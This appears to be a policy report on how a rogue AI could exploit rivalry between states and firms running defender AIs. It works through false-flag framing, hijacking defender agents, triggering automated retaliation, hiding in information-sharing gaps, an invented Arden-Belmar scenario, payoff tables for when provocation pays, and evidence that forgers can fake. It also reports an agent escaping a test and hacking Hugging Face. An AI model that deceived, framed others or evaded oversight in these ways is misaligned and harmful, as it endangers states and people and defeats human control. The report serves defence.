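# How a rogue AI could exploit mutual suspicion among rival defenders, and how defenders can guard against it

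## The problem: rivals who fear each other's defensive AI, and a third party who can use that fear

A rogue AI pursues its own aims outside the control of any person, firm or state. A defender AI is a system that a state or firm runs to find, block or disable hostile systems. Several states and firms are now building defender AIs, mostly to protect computer networks, and each has reason to worry about what a rival's system could do if it were used to attack. A rogue AI could exploit that worry by disguising its own attacks as a rival's, provoking the rivals into attacking each other, or hiding where their distrust keeps anyone from looking.

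Hardly anyone has written specifically about how a rogue AI could exploit rivals' fear of each other's defensive AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, comes close. It argues that a rogue AI would be a new class of threat actor, which threats of punishment might not deter at all. It separately warns that AI may prevent confident attribution, which means identifying who carried out an act and who, if anyone, ordered it. The paper doesn't connect these two points, so the connection is an inference. Much of the reasoning about rogue AIs and rival states is also inference, drawn from theory about states and older cases of human hackers. The paper also allows that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

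### Defender AI so far

Most of the public examples are plans or pilots. In July 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out a plan for a national system called Cyber Shield. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) describes "red" agents that would probe British systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time. Each organisation would control its own agents, the agents would pass warnings to one another, and the system would automatically block networks the NCSC knows to be malicious. The plan has no timeline, and one of its functions, fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, does not yet exist, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

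The US Army has a pilot of its own, Project Griffin. Its agents would read the Army's network sensors and act on what they found faster than human analysts can, for example by changing a firewall setting or patching a flaw. The Army wants an audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, SC Media reported in *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October to support the project.

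None of this would alarm a neighbour very much, but ECHOTRIBBLE might. Army Cyber Command wants the project to provide agents that move through networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets", with minimal human oversight. Stanciuc (2026) found from public records that the command picked one company's bid on 8 October (*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). Documents that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* describe offensive missions as the main focus, so ECHOTRIBBLE is mostly a weapon and only partly a defender AI. But the same command defends the Army's networks and attacks foreign ones, and a foreign government that reads "threats/targets" can't know whether it counts as a threat to defend against or a target to attack.

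### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to be safe, which makes the others less safe, so they gather power too. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

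*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard modern treatment of the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The problem hardly arises between neighbors, since bars on one house's windows don't threaten the house next door, but it arises constantly between states. For example, Britain once needed a navy big enough to guard its shipping, and a navy of that size could also raid anyone's coast, whatever the British intended. The dilemma can arise even when neither side is an aggressor, which helps a third party who wants them to quarrel.

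Jervis argued that two variables make the dilemma better or worse. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. The advantage depends partly on cost. If a dollar of defence cannot offset a dollar of offence, arms races follow. It also depends on timing. If striking first beats waiting, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Jervis expects wars to be frequent when offence has the advantage, and he adds that frequent wars make leaders quick to read ambiguous evidence as proof that others are aggressive. This may be the article's most important point for this report, because a rogue AI would be supplying ambiguous evidence. States that can absorb a first strike are better placed because they can wait and see.

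The other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A fort cannot cross a border, so a state that builds forts and little else gets safer without menacing its neighbours. Jervis thought that a clear difference of this kind would come close to abolishing the dilemma, whereas an advantage for the defence only softens it. Together the variables give four possible worlds:

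| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but rivals may still find policies that suit both |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's arming gives warning | Doubly stable |

Cyber defence belongs in the top row because governments defend their networks partly by breaking into other people's, to learn what is coming and to disrupt attacks, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. The column is harder to settle. Lohn examined how AI would affect nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence and nine that it favours defence, and concluded that no single answer exists. There is some reason to lean towards the left column, where offence has the advantage. According to a maxim that Chismon quotes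 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, an attacker's problems are largely technical, such as whether an exploit is available, while a defender's are largely political. If that is right, attackers can put AI to work sooner than defenders can.

Rivals' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence may matter more than the balance itself. In 1914 most European governments thought that offence had a large advantage, and they acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong. The NCSC has warned that AI could shift the advantage towards attackers, and its counterparts abroad can read that warning.

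*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) rejects offence-defence theory. It argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, whatever their weapons, and almost always compete as a result. On that view, no technical improvement will calm the rivals, and officials should treat their suspicion as permanent. The dispute changes little for planning over the next few years, because rivals are frightened both in Jervis's top row and in Rosato's account.

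A defender AI that can disable a hostile AI abroad is a particularly bad case. It needs a way into machines in another country, probably one its owner prepared in advance, and the means to stop whatever is running there. The same access would let it stop the rival's own defender AI. The rival can see this capability but has to guess how the AI's owner intends to use it. Jervis described a similar problem with anti-submarine forces. A navy might want them only to keep shipping lanes open, but they would also endanger the submarines that carry the other side's nuclear deterrent.

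### Three ways to use the fear

A rogue AI could begin by faking overreach by a rival's defender AI. Overreach means acting beyond the AI's stated purpose, for example by entering another side's networks. The rogue AI would break into a victim's networks itself and leave traces that point to the rival's defender AI. This is a false flag, an act disguised as someone else's. Overreach makes good cover because the victim half expects it, and can believe that the rival's system went too far without believing that the rival's leaders want a war.

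A rogue AI might also do this without forgery, by baiting a real defender AI into following it across a border or by taking one over. The Army has considered the risk of takeover, at least by human adversaries. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who warned that "If we have a bunch of agents roaming around, and they're vulnerable", an attack on the agents would leave the Army exposed.

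The second route is to set off retaliation. This works best against automated response, in which a defender AI takes countermeasures without waiting for human approval. Even automatic blocking, the mild version in the Cyber Shield plan, could antagonize a rival if a rogue AI got the rival's networks onto the list of malicious ones. The rival would see its traffic blocked and might take this as a hostile act. The most extreme outcome is catalytic war, a war between two powers that a third party sets off.

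The third is to hide in the gaps that distrust leaves, which requires no forgery. Rivals do not show each other their logs, admit to break-ins, or let each other's investigators into their data centres. Sharing information is hard even within one country. Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ, whom Muncaster quotes on Cyber Shield, expects the biggest challenge to be getting government, infrastructure operators and private industry to exchange intelligence that they trust and can act on. The gaps between two hostile states must be wider, and a rogue AI that found them could stay hidden in them.

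### An invented case

Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, trade with and spy on each other. Corvo, a firm in Arden, builds Arden's defender AI. Dunmore, a firm in Belmar, runs data centres. A rogue AI posing as a film-rendering company has been renting servers in one of Dunmore's halls for four months.

In the spring, the rogue system broke into Corvo and copied some of the defender AI's code. Corvo noticed and told Arden's government, but nobody abroad. One night in the autumn, the rogue system uses that code to enter Dunmore's network through servers in Arden and shuts down the monitoring software in its own hall.

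Belmar's defender AI has standing permission to disable any server that attacks a Belmar network. At ten past two it disables the servers in Arden, which also handle hospital appointments. Arden's officials know they ordered no attack, so they see an unprovoked foreign attack on hospitals, and before dawn they take down Belmar's customs system in return. In the morning Dunmore's engineers find Corvo's code in their network. It looks like what Belmar has suspected for years, that Arden's defender AI is pursuing threats across the border and taking over Belmar's machines.

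Both governments tell their firms to stop sharing security data. Corvo's report of the theft and evidence that a supposed film-rendering company renders no films would both have cast doubt on the affair, but neither is shared across the border. The rogue system copies itself to a second site.

In this example, each route leads to another. The staged break-in gave Belmar's defender AI grounds to retaliate. Because the retaliation was real, Arden then had evidence of hostility that would remain whatever forensic work on the break-in found. The end of cooperation gave the rogue system more room and time, so its next forgery will be easier to prepare and harder to check. The loop could just as easily have started with a dispute over fishing rights the year before, which would already have opened gaps between the two states.

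If Belmar's rules had made its defender AI wait for a person, or if Corvo's warning had been shared abroad, the break-in would probably have remained a nuisance. The rogue system was also taking a risk. A rogue AI that rivals catch framing one of them becomes their common enemy, and Jervis observes that fear holds coalitions together better than hope of gain does.

### What has happened and what has not

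In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had left a test environment and, on its own, hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an autonomous agent without naming its source, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not at first realise what had happened. The agent was a runaway system, one that acts outside its owner's orders whether or not the owner knows. It was probably not a rogue AI. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it was doing what someone had asked of it, and cheating.

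These accounts mention no attempt by the agent to pass its work off as anyone else's, and there seems to be no public record of an AI system deliberately framing a rival. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than usual, because investigators would have blamed the wrong party if a frame-up had succeeded. Still, framing is so far conjecture, unlike the break-ins, which did happen.

### The order of the work

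An official who has to prevent this should first judge whether a rogue AI could start a quarrel between rivals and would gain from one. If not, the official should spend the money elsewhere. The next step is to examine the evidence from any actual incident to determine whether someone staged it and, if nobody did, whether the rival gave an order or lost control of a system. This takes time, so limits on retaliation, especially automated retaliation, have to be in force before the incident happens. These limits give the official time to question the rival over an incident channel (an agreed line on which rivals warn and question each other about AI incidents) and decide whether to believe the answer. Closing the gaps in which a rogue AI could shelter takes longer, and rivals will do most of it in quiet periods or not at all. The last step is to run exercises that test whether the safeguards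 hold, even in the middle of the night.

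## Judging whether a rogue AI would gain from a quarrel and could start one

Around 1960, strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a small nuclear power might trick the United States and the Soviet Union into destroying each other. Many strategists came to think it unlikely, and an official judging the threat from a rogue AI should start by checking whether their reasons still hold.

### The theory of catalytic war

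Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described the idea in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the academic journal *Daedalus*. He listed five ways a nuclear war could begin, roughly from most to least likely by his own estimate: accidents, games of chicken, deliberate calculation, the escalation of smaller crises, and catalytic war.

Kahn considered two kinds of third party. One is an ambitious nation that ranks third or fourth in the world and wants the top two to knock each other out. He found this scenario implausible, partly because the plotter would run enormous risks, but more because the superpowers would probably build slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. Even so, he thought a third party with enough capability might succeed if it tried hard enough.

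Kahn worried more about a desperate nation, one that thinks only a war can solve its problem. He imagined India losing a war to China and deciding that an American strike on China would save it. India would then accept any method of bringing that strike about. Kahn was also willing to broaden the term "catalytic war" to include any case where a nation draws larger ones into its conflict. By that definition he counted the First World War, which Serbia and Austria set off.

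In *A theory of catalytic war*, Kobe (1962) formally analyzed wars in which a third party attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames another state, and a chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation follows. According to *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018), Kobe worked out matrices for each country covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war.

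An official can use the same approach without the matrices, because the chain has only three steps, any of which can fail. The victim has to blame the intended rival and then retaliate. The rival, which knows it did nothing, has to hit back instead of asking what is going on. If each step has a 50% chance, all three happen one time in eight. In a bad crisis each step becomes more likely, and at 80% each, all three happen about half the time. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has good ones. Hayes notes that analysts put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year, and that these estimates have no objective basis.

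The original worry faded in the 1960s. Hayes explains that either superpower could have retaliated overwhelmingly against China, the small power American strategists had in mind. This is Kahn's point about the plotter's risk, and it applies poorly to a rogue AI, because an AI with copies in several countries may not present a target for retaliation. Kahn's point about slow systems applies much better, because it depends on how the rivals build their defences, not on who is trying to fool them. But someone has to build stops into those defences, and some defender AIs are meant to act faster than people can.

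"Catalytic" also has a different meaning in the nuclear literature. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), Vipin Narang describes a catalytic posture, in which a small nuclear power hints that it might unveil or use its weapons to get a patron, usually the United States, to step in and help. The small state wants its patron to notice what it is doing, whereas the plotter in a catalytic war has to stay hidden.

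James Johnson revived the older idea for AI in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). Johnson's definition is broader than Kobe's because it doesn't require the third party to attack anyone. A simulated attack, such as a false alert, could persuade a state that striking first is its best option. Johnson acknowledges the old objection that a plotter would almost certainly face destruction if its role were discovered, but asks what happens if the plotter doesn't care, as some terrorists might not.

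Johnson's shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point adds a worse variant, the "double-sided" attack, in which the third party hits both states and convinces each that the other is responsible. In Kobe's chain, one government knows it is innocent and has suffered nothing yet, so it has some reason to stay calm. After a double-sided attack, both governments are angry and each thinks the other's denial is a lie. The variant's weakness is that if the victims shared what they knew, they might well notice that someone had attacked them both.

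The plotters in Johnson's work are people, such as terrorists, criminals and states' proxies, who use AI as a tool. The scenarios are fictional, and Johnson says that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. The idea that an AI could itself be the plotter is an inference that goes beyond Johnson's work.

### The Lavon affair and a false news story

In at least one well-documented case, a government tried something similar on a smaller scale. In the summer of 1954, Israeli military intelligence had a ring of Egyptian Jews plant firebombs in Egypt. The targets included a post office, American libraries and cinemas, and the bombings were meant to look like the work of local militants. Britain was negotiating the withdrawal of its troops from the Suez Canal zone, and the plotters hoped that disorder would persuade it to stay. Then a device went off early in one bomber's pocket outside a cinema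 in Alexandria. Egypt arrested the ring and hanged two of its members, and Britain signed the withdrawal agreement that October anyway. The episode is known as the Lavon affair after Israel's defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, who resigned in 1955 but denied giving the order.

The affair weakens the argument that no sane government would run the risk. Officials of a functioning state attacked the property of friendly powers and tried to pin it on someone else. But it is poor evidence that provocation works, because the plotters wanted only to keep troops in place, a much smaller aim than starting a war, and they failed. The case is also little help in judging how well a digital forgery would withstand scrutiny, because a man with a bomb in his pocket gave the ring away. With a rogue AI, there would be nobody to arrest, though it would leave other kinds of traces.

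The second case took almost no effort. In 2016 a site called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded by warning on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then called the story fictitious. Johnson says the incident demonstrates the severe damage that manipulated information could do.

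That seems too strong. It is alarming that a made-up article drew a nuclear warning from a senior official, and it suggests that a flimsy fabrication can be enough to provoke some governments. But the official responded only with a tweet, and a denial was enough to calm things down. Nothing in Johnson's accounts suggests that either country moved any forces. Pakistan and Israel were also not in a crisis with each other at the time. A similar article about India, published in a week when Indian and Pakistani troops were shooting at each other, might have had worse consequences.

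### Would a rogue AI want a quarrel?

A quarrel could distract the people who might otherwise find a rogue AI and stop them from sharing what they know. It could also be a disaster for the AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that most conflicts stop short of war because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Goldstein is writing about war between AIs and people, but the destruction matters to a bystander too. A rogue AI needs chips, electricity and network connections, and data centres would be obvious targets in a serious conflict between two technological powers.

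In the invented case of Arden and Belmar, the rogue system gained when the two governments stopped sharing security data. It would have gained nothing if Arden had cut the power to the data centre where it was hiding. Most rogue AIs would presumably prefer a quarrel that ends cooperation but leaves their servers running. They may have trouble keeping it from escalating further. An incident also makes everyone more alert, and engineers who search a data centre for foreign spies could find the rogue AI instead.

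Some made-up numbers help to show how these considerations trade off. Suppose a successful provocation is worth 10 to the rogue AI, exposure costs it 20, and staying quiet is worth 2. Exposure costs more than success brings because it could unite the rivals against the AI. If the ruse holds with probability *p*, and the AI suffers exposure whenever it doesn't, provocation pays when

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 2

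This gives *p* > 22/30, or about 73%. In general, the threshold is the loss from exposure plus the value of staying quiet, divided by the loss from exposure plus the value of success. A 73% chance of fooling a government and all its investigators is hard to achieve, so on these numbers most rogue AIs should stay quiet.

But different rogue AIs would face different numbers:

| Kind of rogue AI | Value of success | Cost of exposure | Value of staying quiet | Provocation pays above |
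|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 20 | 2 | 73% |
| Growing stronger while it hides | 10 | 20 | 8 | 93% |
| Dependent on data centres that a conflict would damage | 4 | 20 | 2 | 92% |
| Already copied to many places | 10 | 5 | 2 | 47% |
| Likely to be found soon | 10 | 20 | −10 | 33% |
| Indifferent to its own survival | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

Hayes borrows a distinction between "opportunistic" nuclear terrorists, who want quick results, and "patient" ones, who will work for years towards a strategic blow. A patient rogue AI has a strong reason to hide. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, perhaps in sudden jumps, and an AI that expects this of itself would be foolish to pick a fight early. But if it expects the defenders to improve faster than it does, it should act while it still can.

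A rogue AI that expects to be found soon most resembles Kahn's desperate nation, and is probably the kind to worry about most. Staying quiet is no longer safe for it, so a long shot starts to look attractive. Hunting it may therefore prompt it to provoke a quarrel. A government closing in on a rogue AI would be wise to warn its rivals before the AI notices the hunt.

The two-outcome sum leaves out the possibility that a provocation fails without exposing anyone. The victim may ignore it or blame criminals, and the rogue AI goes back to hiding. Suppose the provocation has a 20% chance of success, a 5% chance of exposure, and a 75% chance of leaving the rogue AI where it started, with a value of 2. The expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 + 0.75 × 2, which is 2.5. That is more than the 2 it gets by staying quiet, even though the chance of success is far below the 73% that the two-outcome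 sum requires.

So a low chance of success isn't enough to deter a rogue AI if failure does it little harm. With these numbers, defenders could make provocation not worthwhile by doubling the chance of exposure to 10%, which lowers the expected value to 1.4, or by halving the chance of success, which lowers it to 1.7. Properly investigating small, unexplained incidents would help raise the chance of exposure, since some of them might be failed attempts.

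These calculations assume that the AI weighs its options and estimates its chances reasonably well. A rogue AI could be badly overconfident, and it would have had few opportunities to practise on real governments. Officials can use the calculations to see which safeguards matter, but they shouldn't count on a rogue AI to make the same calculations.

### States usually absorb incidents

States put up with a great deal, which is the main reason to doubt that a rogue AI could start a war. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS *Stark*, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said that the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The United States accepted this and did not retaliate. A government that tolerates such an attack may not go to war over a staged break-in at a data centre.

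Restraint was easier in the *Stark* case, however, because Washington leaned towards Iraq in the war and did not want to fight Iraq. It also knew who had fired, and Iraq apologised. A false flag would implicate a rival the victim already suspects, and that rival would deny responsibility.

Evidence about cyber attacks is closer to the problem. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, studied 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Few won any concession or led to escalation. When rivals responded, they tended to do so at a similar or lower level of severity. The finding deserves a lot of weight because these were real rivals with real grievances.

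Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider offer a possible explanation in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). In survey experiments, they asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to support forceful retaliation when the attack was a cyber attack. This suggests that people treat cyber attacks as a separate category, and that the public may accept it if leaders choose to hold back. But survey respondents don't run governments, and they answer without the pressure of a real crisis.

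*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, considers shifts in the balance of power, preventive wars, easier aggression, social upheaval, accidents and bad advice from AI systems. The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further restraint.

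None of the six pathways involves an AI deliberately setting two states against each other. The closest is accidental action, which includes an AI taking military action after its owners lose control of it. The restraints would still apply to a deliberate provocation, but an AI trying to deceive the states could look for ways around them.

The bargaining model of war, which Goldstein uses, helps to explain why incidents alone rarely cause wars. Suppose Arden and Belmar each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of whatever they are fighting over. By fighting, each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original total, so any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

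To remove that margin, a rogue AI would have to change what the rivals believe about their prospects. With these numbers, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 125%. If Arden came to believe it had an 80% chance while Belmar still thought the odds were even, Arden would expect 64% from a war and Belmar 40%. These add up to 104%, so no peaceful split could satisfy both.

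A staged insult might make Arden furious, but it wouldn't do this, because it wouldn't change Arden's view of who would win. Forged evidence that Belmar's defences had collapsed could be more dangerous, because it might tempt Arden to attack. So could forged evidence that Belmar was about to gain a decisive capability, such as a way to disable Arden's defender AI. Goldstein explains that such power shifts cause wars because the side that expects to fall behind can't trust the other to honour today's bargain tomorrow, so it may prefer to fight now. The model assumes that both sides are mostly rational, and anger could push real leaders to fight even when the model predicts peace. Still, officials should probably be more suspicious of a convenient leak about a rival's secret weapon than of a crude attack that appears to come from the rival.

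### Why the reassuring evidence may not be enough

This record has limits as a guide to what a rogue AI could provoke, because the states in the cyber data mostly had no wish to start a war and presumably chose their targets and methods with that in mind. A rogue AI that wanted a quarrel would choose differently. It might attack hospitals, early-warning radars, or whatever else the victim had publicly called a red line. Rivals who tolerated the attacks in the data may not tolerate one designed to provoke them.

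An average over fifteen years mixes a few crises with long stretches of calm, but a rogue AI can wait for a crisis. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about the other side and take less care to establish who attacked them.

Some past restraint also depended on particular people. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American doctrine favoured striking the Soviet weapons in Cuba before they became operational. President Kennedy held back, partly because he had seen combat and had watched his own bureaucracy botch an invasion of Cuba the year before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and an officer reasoned that the United States was unlikely to attack with so few. According to Brookings, a different officer, or an AI-run control centre, would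 probably have concluded otherwise. If defender AIs respond automatically, there may be no person in a position to question an attack warning or a planned strike.

Nuclear war is probably the hardest conflict for a rogue AI to provoke. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. As its title suggests, humans still might, and a rogue AI could use a false flag to persuade them to, without access to a launch system. But people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons have more reason to stop and check than people deciding whether to block some foreign servers.

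The most serious problem with the reassuring evidence is that it's mostly about war, and a rogue AI may only need the rivals to stop cooperating. For that, the victim has to blame the rival, but nobody has to retaliate, so only one of the three links in the chain has to hold. Suppose broken cooperation is worth 6 to the rogue AI instead of 10, and a staged incident has a 50% chance of causing it and a 5% chance of exposing the AI. If an unnoticed failure is still worth 2, the expected value is 2.9, which is better than staying quiet. A government determined to avoid a war could still give the rogue AI this smaller gain, since suspending a data-sharing agreement is a common way to show displeasure without using force.

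Even the *Stark* case fits this pattern. The United States forgave Iraq and the two governments avoided a fight, but Iraq never let American investigators interview the pilot, which left the evidence incomplete.

A rogue AI has little reason to provoke a quarrel between rivals who share nothing. They have no cooperation to break, and if the AI already benefits from their silence, it would do better to hide than to draw attention to itself. The likeliest targets are therefore pairs that distrust each other but still exchange something useful, such as two competing AI firms that report stolen code to each other, or two governments whose technical teams still talk. An official can start by listing what their own side shares with each rival, then asking which of those exchanges would expose a rogue AI if they continued but would stop after a single provocation.

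## Checking whether evidence against a rival has been staged

When the traces of an attack point to a rival, someone has to work out whether the rival really did it. Human hackers have planted false clues for years, and investigators have learned, partly from their own mistakes, how to tell which clues to trust. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on a rogue AI that was framing someone, so the idea that they would work in that case is an inference.

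### The questions investigators ask

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on company reports and conversations with analysts to explain how attribution works in practice. It describes investigators reducing uncertainty gradually by asking technical, operational and strategic questions, and it rejects the idea that a case is either solvable or hopeless.

The technical questions are how the intruders got in, what code they ran, which servers they used, what hours they worked, and what mistakes they made. The operational questions are about what kind of attacker could have done this. Analysts ask how much preparation and inside knowledge the attack needed, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, and what was happening politically at the time. This should leave them with several competing explanations. The strategic questions are who was responsible and why. At this stage,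 senior officials should challenge the analysts' conclusion and ask for other explanations. If the stakes are high enough, they can have a separate team repeat the whole investigation.

Investigators' answers get less certain as they move from how an intrusion happened to who was behind it and why. Thousands of consistent log entries may establish exactly how an intruder entered and moved through a network but still leave open who it was, and logs rarely show a motive. This helps a forger, who mostly fakes technical evidence, because that evidence looks solid even when it doesn't identify the intruder.

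Defenders can check whether digital evidence has been staged by looking for evidence outside the network. In 1998 the United States discovered a long series of break-ins at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, which it called Moonlight Maze. The digital evidence overwhelmed the FBI at first. Military intelligence then added intercepted communications and human sources. It also used old overhead photographs of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Using all this evidence, investigators could attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

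Investigators also tend to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan suggest that if Saudi officials traced the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to local Shia activists, they might assume that Iran gave the orders, even if the evidence didn't show it. A rogue AI that frames a feared rival would rely on this habit.

Finally, the analysts have to state how uncertain they are. Rid and Buchanan recommend the estimative language promoted by Sherman Kent, a pioneer of American intelligence analysis. American intelligence agencies now give each term a probability range: "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, and "almost certainly" 95–99%. They also state their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the sources. So a report might call a rival the likely culprit but express low confidence because all the evidence came from one network. An official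 who suspects a false flag should pay particular attention to the confidence level.

### Four cases that misled people

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into a string of American military computers. Some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the connections back through one hijacked machine after another to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had been coaching them. Nobody in the case, known as Solar Sunrise, had tried to make Iraq look responsible. Officials suspected Iraq because they were already expecting trouble from it, and the route and timing of the intrusions seemed to fit.

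The attackers who knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015 posed as Islamic State supporters, calling themselves the CyberCaliphate and filling its social media pages with messages backing the group. Gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe, and French prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. By June, investigators were looking at APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. One clue was that the CyberCaliphate's website shared hosting with servers APT28 had used. France did not formally blame Russian military intelligence until 2025.

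Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, was a more careful forgery. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while other parts reminded analysts of Chinese or Russian groups. The strongest link to Lazarus was a block of data recording which tools had built the program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that this record didn't match the rest of the program, which had been built with newer tools. Somebody had copied the record from real Lazarus malware. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. North Korea had sent athletes to those Games during a rare easing of tensions with the South, so a hasty accusation could have done diplomatic harm.

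In the Turla case, the misleading tools and servers really were Iranian. Turla is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. In October 2019, Britain's NCSC and the American National Security Agency reported that Turla had broken into an Iranian group's servers and was using them, along with Iranian tools, against victims mostly in the Middle East. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know. The NCSC had earlier described two of the tools as Turla's own and had to correct this. The order of events at each victim helped investigators tell the groups apart, as did signs that Turla was searching the internet for back doors the Iranians had left.

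Turla's method is the nearest human precedent for a rogue AI that takes over a rival's defender AI. A victim could correctly trace such an attack to the rival's machines and still blame the wrong culprit. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, an operation's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that government.

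In the two staged attacks, the forgers prepared what people would look at first but neglected something less visible. Investigators can therefore check whether a suspicious clue is consistent with parts of the attack that a forger had no reason to think about. A rogue AI might be more thorough than these forgers, but it would have to be thorough everywhere, including in places it can't inspect.

The corrections were slow. The one in Solar Sunrise took a few weeks, Kaspersky needed about a month to expose the forged record, and the NCSC corrected its advisory on Turla nearly two years after publishing it. In the invented case, Arden took down Belmar's customs system before dawn, which left far less time than any of these corrections took.

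### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

An official without technical training can still ask how hard each piece of evidence would have been to fake. Rid and Buchanan discuss most of the kinds of evidence below, but the ranking is an inference from their examples and the four cases.

| Evidence | What a forger would need | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Language in the code, working hours, a public claim of responsibility | Almost nothing | Hardly at all on its own |
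| Common hacking tools and habits that match a known group | Published reports about the group | A little |
| Servers that the rival's hackers have used before | Control of those servers, or space near them | Somewhat |
| Rare code that the rival keeps private | A theft, or a lot of skilled work | A good deal, unless someone has stolen it |
| Detailed knowledge of an obscure target, and signs of expensive testing | Long espionage and sometimes rare equipment | A good deal |
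| Records that an uninvolved company holds | A second break-in, at that company | Strongly, if the company is honest |
| Human sources, intercepts and imagery that agree with one another | Deception of several separate collectors at once | Most strongly |

Rid and Buchanan warn that an attacker's working hours and language are easy to fake, though investigators routinely use both. Evidence that an attack required rare knowledge or equipment is harder to fake. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, needed precise details of the machines in one guarded plant, and probably some centrifuges to test it on, which left very few suspects. Duqu, a related program that appeared later, shared code with Stuxnet that was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both.

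A capable rogue AI would change parts of this ranking. Rid and Buchanan reasoned that no non-state group was likely to be able to test something like Stuxnet. A rogue AI might get past obstacles of skill, but it would have more trouble where the obstacle is a physical object or a person. Intercepted messages fall in between, because an AI inside the rival's email system could write the messages that the victim's spies then intercept. Intelligence from before the incident is therefore more reliable than intelligence that turns up conveniently afterwards, since a forger would have had to start earlier.

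In the case of Arden and Belmar, Dunmore's engineers found code that was private to Corvo. This would normally be good evidence, but it became nearly worthless once the rogue system stole the code. Belmar had no way of knowing about the theft because Corvo told nobody abroad.

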